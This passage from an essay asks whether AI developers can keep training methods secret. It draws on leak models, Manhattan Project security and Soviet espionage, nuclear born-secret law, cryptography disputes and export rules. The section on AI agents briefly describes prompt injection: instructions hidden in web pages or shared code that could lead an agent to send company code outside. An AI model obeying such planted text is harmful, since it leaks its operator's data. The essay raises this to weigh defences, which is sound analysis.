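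Leaks are also not independent. A hacker who gets into a team's chat system may learn what all its members know at once, and a rival may hire several of them together. So adding one more person to a team that already shares everything may increase the risk by less than the formula implies. Halving a team that shares one chat system may also do little to protect the secret from a hacker.

### Counting the people who matter

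The model's lasting lesson is that the number of people who could leak a secret matters, and that this number can be much smaller than the payroll. For a hoaxed Moon landing, Grimes counted all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak. Hagen suggests that perhaps a few hundred would have been in a position to leak the truth, about a thousand times fewer.

Grimes later replied to this kind of objection in the 2021 paper, arguing that dividing up a secret would not save a medical conspiracy because scientists check each other's claims and would discover the fraud. That may be true of a false claim about vaccines, but an AI company that conceals a working method makes no false claim for outsiders to expose. Outsiders may discover the same method, but that doesn't make the company's own staff more likely to leak it.

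Headcounts at AI companies mainly show how fast the companies are growing. In 2023 The Information put OpenAI's staff at 770, about twice as many as in February of that year, and Anthropic's at 300. By September 2026 Anthropic's staff had grown to almost eighteen times that size, but it includes people in sales and operations, who don't need to know how the company trains its models.

Aschenbrenner's "dozens" is only a guess, and the number must vary from one secret to another. The count should also include people who could discover a secret without being told. The philosopher M. R. X. Dentith, whom Hagen discusses, observed that none of Grimes's three whistleblowers was part of the conspiracy he exposed. They came across it through their work. Hagen concludes that the relevant group is everyone in a position to find out, although he doubts that anyone could measure it. At an AI company,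 that group would include any employee who could open the code or read the team's messages. Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, so in 2024 N may have been much closer to the total number of employees than to the number who needed to know. Keeping a method out of presentations would not reduce N much if every employee could still look it up.

Reducing N from 5,000 to 50 may also reduce the risk by much less than a factor of 100, because those 50 are the people who understand the work best. Competitors will offer them the most money, and foreign spies will take the most interest in them. If they already accounted for most of the risk, excluding everyone else would reduce it comparatively little. A company could try to offset this by choosing them carefully and paying them enough to stay.

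### Would government employees leak less?

Grimes's cases don't support the idea, suggested by the contrast between private AI companies and the government-run bomb project, that public employees keep secrets better. All three secrets belonged to government agencies. Robbins notes that two of the three agencies work in law enforcement or security, where secrecy is part of the job and the penalties for breaking it are severe. Snowden went ahead with his disclosures even though they carried the greatest risks.

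Grimes didn't include any companies, so these cases can't show that companies are better at secrecy either. They do show that public employment doesn't reduce p to zero.

If a government hired a developer's researchers and gave them the same work, N would stay the same. The move would help only if it lowered p, for instance through vetting and the threat of prison, or if the government also restricted who could see what. The Manhattan Project employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak. For that many people, Grimes's formula with the low p gives a 70% chance of exposure within three years, but most of the project's workers did not know they were helping to build a bomb.

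### When AI does more of the research

If software can do work that used to take a whole team, a developer could employ fewer researchers, which would reduce N without hiding anything from those who remain. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, by the company's own rating. Claude also wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code that month, according to a stock-market filing described in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026). According to the same filing, the company increasingly uses Claude to run experiments and prepare training data.

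Anthropic's headcount rose more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, even as its use of Claude grew rapidly. But its revenue grew much faster, and many of the new employees may be serving customers, so the rise in headcount doesn't show whether more or fewer people now know any particular method.

Automation could also change how much each person knows. Rai reports that Anthropic's engineers now spend more time directing and reviewing the AI's work and less writing code. Imagine a training pipeline with five parts, each built by a separate team of ten engineers, and two managers who understand the whole. If AI systems take over most of the programming, ten engineers might be able to supervise all five parts without separate managers. The number of people who know anything about the pipeline would fall from 52 to ten, but the number who understand all of it would rise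 from two to ten. A rival would then find it easier to learn the whole method by hiring one person.

The figures are invented, and a developer could avoid this by assigning each supervisor only one part. But it would then lose some of the efficiency it gained from automation, because a supervisor who sees every part can find problems that arise between parts.

### AI agents as people in the know

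Software that does the research also needs access to the secrets. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, has to read the code it is changing and often the documents that explain it. A company may run thousands of copies at once, and any copy that can send data outside the company is a new route for leaks.

An AI agent wouldn't leak secrets in some of the ways people do. Competitors can't hire it away with a higher salary, and it doesn't socialize. Its employer can also record every file it opens and every message it sends, which would be much harder with a person. But an outsider can hide instructions in a web page or shared code that the agent is likely to read. If the agent follows them, it could send the company's code to an outside server.

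Grimes's formula is a poor guide to this risk because copies of the same model are not independent. A hidden instruction that works on one copy will probably work on many others. If an attacker can keep trying until a trick works, running 50 copies instead of 5,000 would therefore reduce the risk by much less than the formula implies. A developer would probably reduce the risk more by limiting which files each copy can open and preventing it from contacting outside computers. However, an agent that can't see related code or search the web will be less useful for research.

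Where the agent runs also affects N. If a developer uses another company's coding assistant, some of the supplier's staff may be able to see its code, and the developer can't control how many. A developer that uses its own model avoids this, but it may be tempted to train the model on its code and internal messages to make it a better assistant. Some of the company's know-how could then end up in the weights. Anyone who stole the weights might be able to get the model to explain methods that would otherwise take an expert a long time to work out, although it is uncertain how much the model would reproduce accurately.

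## What secrecy achieved for the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project was more like today's AI industry than people usually assume. Most of the people who built the atomic bomb also worked for companies, and the project leaked more than its reputation suggests.

The US Army ran the project largely through contractors. The chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak, each operated a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Even the Los Alamos laboratory, in New Mexico, worked under a contract with the University of California. The usual figure for the workforce, about 125,000, comes from an official graph of contractors' employees. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, traced it to a once-secret personnel report, which gives a peak of 125,310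 in June 1944.

Many more people passed through the project. The same report shows about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that around 485,000 of them came before the war ended, though the count may include some people twice. Hanford's construction crews lost an average of 20% of their workers every month. Three people resigned there for every one managers dismissed, and about one in seven of those who resigned had found another job.

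So the bomb project's workforce was at least as mobile as the AI industry's. But a carpenter who left Hanford took almost no useful knowledge with him, whereas a researcher who leaves an AI company may know how it trains its models. The history gives little support to the idea that secrecy requires government employees, since companies did much of the work. It fits a narrower version of premise 2, because the state wrote the security rules, paid for them and could punish people who broke them.

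### How most of the workforce stayed ignorant

The programme's leaders handed it to the Army in 1942 partly because they thought the Army was best prepared to enforce secrecy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security and the Manhattan Project*. The Nuclear Museum's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) describes how the Army chose remote sites and surrounded them with barbed wire and guarded checkpoints. Investigators checked applicants' backgrounds, and Hanford and Oak Ridge turned a great many away. Censors monitored the press and the staff's communications.

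Under compartmentalization, the Army not only divided up technical details but also hid the purpose of the work. When Bill Wilcox asked at his job interview what he would be doing at Oak Ridge, the interviewer said only that it was secret, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* *Loose Talk*, Shapin's 2021 review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, reports Wellerstein's guess that perhaps 1% of the employees knew before Hiroshima that they were working on an atomic weapon. That would be about 1,250 people at the peak, or nearly 5,000 if he meant everyone who had worked on the project.

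Some workers also informed on each other. Ray Smith, the historian of Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant, tells of a man who described his wartime duties at a club meeting. Whenever the man overheard someone discussing the project, he had to write what they said on a card and send it to the "ACME Finance Company". If he heard nothing all week, he had to send a blank card. When he asked who else had done this, about half the room raised their hands. Most people at Oak Ridge first learned what they had been making when they read the newspaper of 6 August 1945.

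General Leslie Groves, who directed the whole project, wanted nobody to know more than their job required, but the scientists at Los Alamos resisted. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's scientific director, told Groves that technical progress required letting scientists talk freely across their specialisms, and Groves let them.

The result was a system of coloured badges, which the physicist Jeremy Bernstein describes in a review for Inference (2021). People with yellow badges, such as guards, could enter the technical area but were not allowed to learn anything classified. Clerks and warehouse staff had blue badges, and the laboratory told them only things like names and schedules. Technicians and secretaries with red badges could know a lot about their own jobs but nothing beyond them. Scientists with white badges could attend a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's work, so a spy with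 a white badge could learn a great deal.

Part of the secrecy kept American politicians, rather than foreign rivals, from learning about the bomb. By Groves's count, officials had formally told only seven members of Congress about it as the project neared its end. Harry Truman didn't learn of it while he was vice-president. In an interview reported in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, Wellerstein argued that Congress was in a sense a bigger threat to the project than enemy governments, because it could have cut off the money. Keeping legislators ignorant may have protected the project, but it doesn't show that secrecy can keep a method from a capable rival.

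### Loose talk

During the Manhattan Project, Army counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,500 cases in which project information had reached unauthorised people, as well as about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage. These counts come from the Army's official history, declassified in 2014 and summarised in FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. The head of the wartime Office of Censorship nevertheless called the bomb the "best-kept single secret of the war", according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*.

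Most of the 1,500 cases seem to have been accidents. In 1943, for example, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235. Agents traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless. Employees who talked too much usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act. The Army's historians thought patriotism and loyalty to the troops did more to keep people quiet than the law did.

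The worst press slip came in March 1944, when John Raper, a Cleveland Press reporter, wrote about a "forbidden city" he had come across on holiday in New Mexico. He gave the name and location of Los Alamos, mentioned Oppenheimer as its director and alluded to work on explosives, according to the Nuclear Museum. Wellerstein thinks the Army's work on an atomic super-weapon was already something of an open secret in Washington.

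None of this would have helped anyone design a bomb. But a hint that a large project exists can matter to a government that has not decided whether to start its own, and a halt in publishing can be such a hint. Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that British and American scientists had suddenly almost stopped publishing on fission. In April 1942 he wrote directly to Stalin to warn him, according to the US Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995). Western physicists had withheld their papers to keep Germany from learning about the bomb, but this also gave the Soviet Union a reason to look into building one.

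### What the spies passed on

No German or Japanese spy got into the project, but several Soviet ones did. The table lists four of those whom historians have identified.

| Spy | Position | What he passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in the British team at Los Alamos | Detailed information on the plutonium bomb's design, and data on separating uranium with magnets |
| Theodore Hall | Young American physicist at Los Alamos | Information on implosion that supplemented and confirmed Fuchs's, and methods of separating uranium |
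| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Information on implosion, and a sample of part of the triggering mechanism |
| Allan Nunn May | British physicist on the Canadian reactor project | What he knew of the reactor work, and a tiny sample of uranium-235 |

By one historical count, Soviet intelligence obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project. Most of the atomic spies volunteered out of sympathy with communism rather than for money. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were at Los Alamos at the same time, and none knew the others were spying.

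Compartments limited what any one spy could give away. Fuchs, for instance, seems to have known little about how to produce plutonium. But the compartments could not protect the bomb's design from the people designing it. When the British arrested Fuchs in 1950, David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs "was not on the edge of things, he was in the middle".

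The Army and the FBI stopped some spies. When they learned that Soviet agents were approaching physicists at Berkeley, they put the physicists under surveillance and, where they could, had them drafted and posted away from sensitive work. A private employer cannot have its staff drafted. But the two agencies were on bad terms and divided the job between them. *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* describes how Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project, got away with spying even though both agencies had identified him.

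Groves also chose not to impose strict political tests. He knew that some of his scientists had communist links, but he believed such tests would deprive the project of people it needed. He later admitted to Congress that his security staff were better at preventing leaks than at catching spies, according to *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a set of historians' reviews of *Restricted Data*. The Department of Energy's historians doubt that anyone could have kept Soviet intelligence out, given how many Americans sympathised with communism.

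Los Alamos provides a rough leak rate to compare with those Grimes calculated. Wellerstein's figures show a couple of thousand people working there at most, and historians now know of four spies, since Klehr and Haynes identified another, Oscar Seborer, in 2019. Four spies among 2,000 people over two years is one for every 1,000 people per year, about four times the higher of Grimes's two rates. The employment figures may leave out soldiers, but even with twice as many workers, the rate would be about double Grimes's higher one. The figure doesn't transfer directly to AI companies, because it comes from a single laboratory at a time when many educated people admired the Soviet Union, but it suggests that technical secrets can leak faster than the scandals Grimes studied.

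The Army did not know how badly it had failed to stop espionage. Its official history claimed that prompt action had prevented spies from passing on "any substantial amount of Project information". Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, points out that this was wrong, despite extensive efforts by counterintelligence agents, one of whom had worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years to watch suspects.

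### What Hiroshima and the Smyth Report gave away

The destruction of Hiroshima revealed that an atomic bomb was possible, which Shapin calls the biggest secret. Before then, a government considering a bomb programme had to risk a vast sum on something that might never work. Germany and Japan both had small programmes, but neither expected anyone to build a bomb during the war. After 6 August 1945, everyone knew that a country with enough knowledge and resources could build one. Stalin already knew about the American project from his spies, so he learned less from Hiroshima than other leaders did.

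Within a week of the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published a history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. It became a bestseller, selling more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946. Smyth explained the physics of chain reactions, the main methods of producing bomb material and how the work was organised. Even physicists on the project first learned from it what their colleagues elsewhere had been doing.

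Though strict about secrecy, Groves had commissioned this official account partly because he needed to explain how he had spent about $2 billion of public money. Some officials also thought that citizens of a democracy had a right to know about the bomb. Thousands of Groves's former employees were now free to talk, and reporters wanted to question them. The account told the former employees what they could safely discuss, and Groves hoped that this would stop them from revealing more.

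The government approved information for the book if it was already common knowledge among experts, would soon come out anyway, or was inessential to building a bomb. Smyth therefore left out implosion. He also wrote much more about physics than about the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering, which the government considered more sensitive. This unintentionally led many readers to think the secret of the bomb was a piece of physics.

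Soviet engineers found Smyth's book very useful, according to the historian Michael Gordin in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009). They used it as a guide to methods of separating uranium and as a list of problems to solve. It was also an introductory textbook for the thousands of engineers and workers the state had drafted into the programme. Groves had assumed that only advanced technical details mattered, whereas his critics thought that a rival would save time just by knowing the general outline. Gordin thinks the critics were more right than wrong. But neither side knew how much Soviet spies had already supplied, including some of what Smyth had left out.

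### How much time espionage saved

The Soviet Union tested its copy of the American plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. Historians disagree about when the test would have happened without espionage.

In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway wrote that, by the best estimates, the Soviet Union would have built an atomic bomb in 1951 or 1952 without espionage, so spying saved it two or three years. He thought it could have succeeded on its own because it had strong physicists and radiochemists and competent engineers, and its scientists had already worked out much about chain reactions by 1941. The same expertise allowed them to make good use of what the spies sent. Holloway's estimate is a historian's judgement, not the result of a detailed model of the Soviet programme. The Department of Energy more cautiously estimates that espionage saved at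 least 12 to 18 months.

Gordin considers it an open question whether stolen data saved the Soviet programme any time at all. Soviet scientists could not trust the data, which might have been American disinformation, so they checked it laboriously. They also had to adapt it, because Soviet solder, washers and epoxies differed from American ones. Even where engineers had the full American details, they had to measure the properties of their own materials. According to two of the reviewers in Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, Wellerstein similarly holds that espionage did not speed up the Soviet bomb by much, "if at all". He told D'Agostino (2021) that Soviet scientists used Fuchs's data to coordinate their investigations and check their own results, rather than as a blueprint.

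But checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, so the stolen material probably saved some design time. Gordin's doubt is more convincing if the pace depended on how fast the plants could produce plutonium. A finished design would then have had to wait for the plutonium, so saving a year of design work would not have brought the test forward by a year. The spies also passed on some information about the plants, which makes it hard to separate their effect on design from their effect on plutonium production.

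Gordin accepts that the espionage at least reduced uncertainty. That could have mattered a lot even if it saved little time on average. The leaders of the Soviet programme had reason to fear execution if the first test failed, and two separate sources at Los Alamos had given them the same design. Without the spies, they might have done as well or lost years on an approach that didn't work.

If Holloway is right, perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly from four years to six or seven. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South before he had the bomb, but supported one in 1950, partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the United States from intervening. A longer monopoly might therefore have delayed or prevented the Korean War, but this is speculation, since Stalin had other reasons for his decision.

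### Scarce material and other brakes

Most of the effort in building the first bombs went into making fissile material, whose atoms can sustain the chain reaction that causes the explosion. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a uranium bomb needs, and separating it from the rest took huge plants. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a country has to make it in a reactor and extract it chemically.

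In November 1945 Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that the Americans should keep their practical production methods secret, and that this wasn't a matter of scientists "sending over formulas". The American government's Acheson-Lilienthal Report went further the following year and proposed international control of uranium in place of secrecy about ideas. The plan failed amid the distrust of the early Cold War, and Congress chose to guard information instead.

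Stolen designs did little to reduce the industrial work of the Soviet bomb programme. Its leaders had the American design and Smyth's book, yet Wellerstein has seen estimates that it employed about 600,000 people, roughly as many as the American programme.

The Nth Country Experiment suggests that secrecy about the basic design had largely stopped working by the mid-1960s. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Many more could build them, but most of these have promised not to by signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some, such as Germany and Japan, rely on American protection. Others found the bomb too expensive or gave up under pressure from abroad. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that whether a country that tried to get the bomb succeeded did not usually depend on information that someone could write down.

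Alex Wellerstein concludes in *Restricted Data* that the value of secrets "appears overblown", but he admits that after years of study he still doesn't know whether nuclear secrecy works. It is hard to tell partly because nobody can observe a world in which the United States published everything. If secrecy made another country's programme spend two extra years on a design problem, there may be no record of what information would have saved that time.

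When asked for the best argument on the other side, Wellerstein said that secrecy might add enough time or expense to a country's programme to allow more diplomacy. He called this "not crazy", though hard to prove. A delay of a year or two could be valuable if a government used it to negotiate a treaty or reassure a frightened ally. The evidence fits this modest argument fairly well. Secrecy did not permanently stop any capable and determined state from building a bomb, but better secrecy could plausibly have delayed the Soviet Union longer.

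### What carries over to AI

The wartime project shows that company employees can work under strict state secrecy. But the bombing of Hiroshima revealed to the world that an atomic bomb could be built. Similarly, when a developer releases an AI model that solves a problem no earlier model could solve, every competitor learns that a solution exists, even if the developer explains nothing.

AI developers face the same tradeoff that Oppenheimer and Groves argued over. A developer that prevents its researchers from discussing each other's work may lose ideas, but letting them talk means each researcher has more to give away. Los Alamos accepted this risk and allowed discussion, and Soviet intelligence benefited.

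The Army's greatest success was keeping around 99% of its workers ignorant of the goal, which an AI developer would find almost impossible to repeat. Everyone at a frontier developer knows that the company builds AI models, and the public can use many of those models. A developer can still hide a particular training method from most of its staff, but not the purpose of their work. A larger share of its staff than of the Army's workers would therefore understand the value of what they overheard.

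The bomb project also needed complete secrecy for only about three years, during a war that gave people a strong reason to cooperate. AI developers have no agreed date after which their methods will stop mattering. They also compete for staff, whereas DuPont and Union Carbide worked for the same customer and had no rival bomb makers trying to hire their engineers.

### Are advanced chips like fissile material?

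Supporters of export controls sometimes compare advanced AI chips with enriched uranium. Both are hard to make, depend on a few very complicated plants, and are much easier to count than ideas. If the comparison holds, governments could worry less about secrecy, because a rival that knew all the methods would still lack the chips to use them.

Critics can point to several differences between fissile material and AI chips. Fissile material has a few specialised uses, while companies sell advanced chips in large numbers, and customers can rent them over the internet without importing any. A bomb of a given design also needs a minimum amount of material, but AI has no such minimum, because a developer with fewer chips can train a smaller model or train for longer. Finally, every bomb needs its own plutonium, whereas anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them freely and needs far fewer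 chips to run the model than its developer needed to train it.

Better methods keep reducing the number of chips an AI developer needs. This is another common objection, but the contrast with nuclear weapons is smaller than it appears, because know-how also reduced the amount of scarce material a bomb needed. An implosion bomb squeezes its core, and the amount of material needed for a chain reaction falls with the square of the density, so doubling the density cuts the amount to a quarter.

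New ways of producing the material helped too. The Soviet Union captured Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, and assigned him to design a centrifuge for separating uranium, though he had never seen a centrifuge. Bernstein reports that Zippe's machine was orders of magnitude more efficient than the wartime American version, which had failed to produce enough enriched uranium. After his release in 1956, Zippe took his expertise to the West. Iran's centrifuges are modified versions of his design, and A. Q. Khan built Pakistan's programme on related technology.

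The Soviet case shows how a leak can weaken a control on materials. During and after the war, the United States and Britain tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore. The Soviet Union had mostly poor ore and would have struggled to separate enough uranium-235 from it for the simpler gun-type bomb. The same ore was good enough for making plutonium, but plutonium works only in an implosion bomb. Fuchs and Hall had given the Soviets the design of one.

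Chip controls have a similar weakness. If Liang was right that weaker methods require four times as much computing power, obtaining the best foreign methods would have helped a Chinese developer as much as quadrupling its supply of chips. Governments that rely on chip controls therefore have more reason to protect the methods, even if they can only delay their spread.

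## State control of knowledge produced in private hands

A government that wants to protect AI methods has to control knowledge that it mostly didn't produce or pay for. According to premise 2, companies lack a state's means of enforcing secrecy. But a state can sometimes impose its own rules on private work. The United States has tried this with nuclear physics, cryptography and, in June 2026, two AI models.

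### Secret from the moment it exists

American officials usually make information secret by deciding to classify it. The executive order on classification lets them classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for the government. The order normally doesn't cover a privately funded researcher's notes.

Congress made an exception for nuclear weapons in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called Restricted Data. This covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power. Anything in the category is secret from the moment it exists and stays secret unless officials declassify it, so lawyers call it "born secret". Congress kept the rule in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, although it wrote that law partly to let private companies into nuclear power.

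Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the rule on Restricted Data applies equally to a government laboratory, a company or an undergraduate working alone. People who pass on Restricted Data can go to prison if they had reason to believe that somebody would use it to harm the United States. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop anyone who "is about to" break the law. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources to show that plutonium needed stronger safeguards. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

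The rule has applied to companies too. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021) describes how, from the 1960s, firms that hoped to profit from centrifuges and laser fusion ran into some of the government's most closely guarded secrets. One of them, KMS Industries of Ann Arbor, Michigan, wanted to generate power by firing lasers at tiny pellets of hydrogen fuel until the nuclei fused. The physicist Keith Brueckner had worked on the idea for KMS, but he had also advised the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear programme. The physics of compressing a pellet is close to that of a hydrogen bomb, and the Commission treated the company's calculations as Restricted Data. It eventually let KMS continue at the company's own expense, under the Commission's secrecy rules. In 1974 the subsidiary KMS Fusion reported fusion reactions in laser-compressed pellets, before the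 government's own laboratories did.

*Nuclear Secrecy* (2021), from the Federation of American Scientists' Secrecy News, calls this power over private work "constitutionally questionable" and dates its most recent use to 2001, when the Department of Energy classified information about the Australian company Silex Systems' method of enriching uranium with lasers.

Both companies had strong reasons to cooperate. Anyone who wanted to sell fusion power or enriched uranium in the United States would need the government's permission anyway. The government also had its own experts in both fields, who could recognise a sensitive result. The government has much less experience of training frontier models, so its officials might struggle to tell which of a developer's many experiments mattered.

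### The hydrogen bomb article

The most famous test of the born-secret rule involved Howard Morland, a journalist and activist who wanted to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. He had little training in physics and no security clearance. He interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had devised the bomb's central idea with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam in 1951. Morland worked out that the bomb has two separate stages, and that radiation from an atomic bomb in the first compresses the fusion fuel in the second.

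In 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish Morland's article. Its editors sent the Department of Energy a draft to check, and when they refused to remove the sensitive parts, the government sued. The government conceded that much of the information was public, but argued that Morland had combined concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

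Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Judge Robert Warren thought this case was different because the article contained technical information about a weapon. He weighed the risk of wrongly restricting free speech against the risk of helping to bring about a nuclear war. In March 1979 he granted a preliminary injunction, with some apprehension.

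The injunction did not keep the bomb design secret. A researcher for the magazine's defense found a report with hydrogen bomb data on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, after officials had declassified it by mistake, but Warren kept the injunction in place. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons, then described the design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. *The Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September 1979. The government abandoned its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November.

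The lawsuit delayed the article by some months, but it also drew attention to Morland's theory and suggested that he was right. Wilson asks whether the government leaked the secret by trying to suppress the drawings. A similar lawsuit over an AI method could do more damage. Few readers of *The Progressive* could have built a hydrogen bomb, but a rival AI developer that learned which method the government wanted to suppress could start testing it the same week.

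Because the government withdrew, no higher court ever decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

### A translator in Amsterdam

American secrecy law also has little effect on foreign companies. In the early 1970s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were jointly developing centrifuges to enrich uranium for power stations. They kept the designs secret, but private contractors did some of the work. One contractor, the Amsterdam engineering firm FDO, hired the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan in 1972.

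In 1974 Khan, who was fluent in German and Dutch, spent about two weeks at the enrichment plant in Almelo, where he translated German documents on one of the most advanced centrifuges. A colleague, Frits Veerman, grew suspicious after seeing centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and warned their employer. At the end of 1975 Khan left for Pakistan with designs and a list of companies that supplied the parts. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

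Three governments had used their legal power to classify this technology. It still leaked, because the project's contractor gave translation work to Khan without thinking through his access. Khan's list of suppliers also helped Pakistan buy components that it could not yet make. Even so, Pakistan needed until about the mid-1980s to enrich enough uranium for a weapon. Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

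### The NSA and the cryptographers

Cryptography, the science of secret codes, resembles AI research more closely than bomb design does. Its methods are mathematics and software, as useful to banks as to spies. Until the 1970s the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, dominated the field in the United States. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key, an idea that British government cryptographers had already found and kept secret. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) soon turned the idea into a practical system, RSA.

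In July 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, apparently on his own initiative. He warned that researchers who presented work on encryption at an international conference might be breaking the law, because the government classed encryption as a munition. MIT held back copies of the paper on RSA encryption for some months. Stanford's lawyers advised Martin Hellman to present his students' papers himself, since the university could defend a professor more easily. He did, and nobody prosecuted him.

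The NSA then used the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Under this law, a defence agency can ask the patent office to order an inventor to keep an invention secret, even if the inventor developed it privately. In 1978 the office sent secrecy orders to George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device, and to a group in Seattle that had invented a cheap voice scrambler. The recipients complained publicly, and the government withdrew both orders within months.

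In 1981 a study group of mostly academics recommended a voluntary system in which cryptographers would send their papers to the NSA before publication but could ignore its advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers cooperated, but the NSA had no power over those who refused or over foreigners. Academic cryptography kept growing, and the system gradually lost its importance.

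Export rules on software lasted longer and had more effect. In the early 1990s American companies could generally export only products with weak encryption, typically with 40-bit keys. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, such keys, and in 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez found one by trying them on about 120 workstations for eight days. Each additional bit doubles the work, so searching for one of the 128-bit keys that companies sold at home would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long. Foreign cryptographers knew how to use longer keys, but many foreign customers still used American software with weak ones. The export rules slowed the spread of strong encryption products for years without keeping the knowledge secret.

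Export rules on encryption were hard to enforce. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years. During that time MIT Press published the source code as a book, because the export rules treated printed text more leniently. The prosecutors eventually dropped the matter.

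Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court. He wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle with a paper about it, and officials had told him he would need to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, backed his lawsuit. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and in 1999 an appeal court agreed by two votes to one.

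The appeal court withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein v. United States*, which people often cite as settled law, so that more judges could rehear the case. The government then removed most of the export restrictions in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. That year another appeal court ruled, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, that source code is protected speech, but it did not decide whether the export rules were valid. By then software companies had spent years telling the government that the rules were losing them customers to foreign competitors. That pressure probably did as much as the courts to end the dispute.

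### Which powers reach AI

Zhang and Henderson argue that the born-secret rule may already apply to some AI models. If a model gives a user instructions for building a nuclear bomb, its developer may be communicating Restricted Data, even if the model combined public sources, as Morland did. The Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena the developer to examine the model's answers.

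The consequences depend on who holds the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter the model's answers, so perhaps only the dangerous answers would be born secret. Filters on an open-weight model are extremely hard to maintain, so the weights might count as Restricted Data as soon as training put the information into them. A developer that had already published the weights could not take them back.

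A prosecutor would also have to prove that the developer had reason to believe the information would harm the United States. Zhang and Henderson expect this to be fairly easy. Judge Warren seems to have inferred it from the danger of Morland's article, and AI companies have publicly warned that their models might help people make nuclear weapons. But this argument relies heavily on Warren's preliminary ruling, which no other court has to follow. Zhang and Henderson also doubt that restricting information makes sense if an ordinary person can get a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest that the government might do better to intervene later in the process.

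None of this would protect a method for training models, because Restricted Data covers only nuclear information. To protect AI methods in the same way, Congress would have to create a new category, which would be hard to define. Atomic weapon design is a narrow subject with few civilian uses, but a definition that covered better ways of training language models would probably also cover a lot of what universities teach and what ordinary software companies use.

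The Invention Secrecy Act has no such limit on subject matter, so it could in principle cover a training method. A secrecy order lasts a year, the government can renew it indefinitely, and an inventor who disobeys can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. But the patent office can act only on inventions it knows about, normally from patent applications. Patent offices usually publish applications, so a developer that wants to hide a method from competitors will avoid filing and rely on trade-secret law. The Act would therefore mainly affect methods that their owners were willing to reveal.

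The government could also pay a developer to do its research under a classified contract. Ordinary classification rules would then apply, and the developer's staff would need security clearances. The company would have to agree to this, willingly or under pressure.

### When a conversation is an export

Export law is the existing power that comes closest to controlling what AI researchers tell each other. The Commerce Department's rules cover "technology" as well as goods, and technology includes information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. If the department put a training method on its control list for all foreign countries, a company in San Francisco would need a licence before one of its engineers could explain the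 method to a Canadian colleague on a work visa. The rule does not cover permanent residents or published information.

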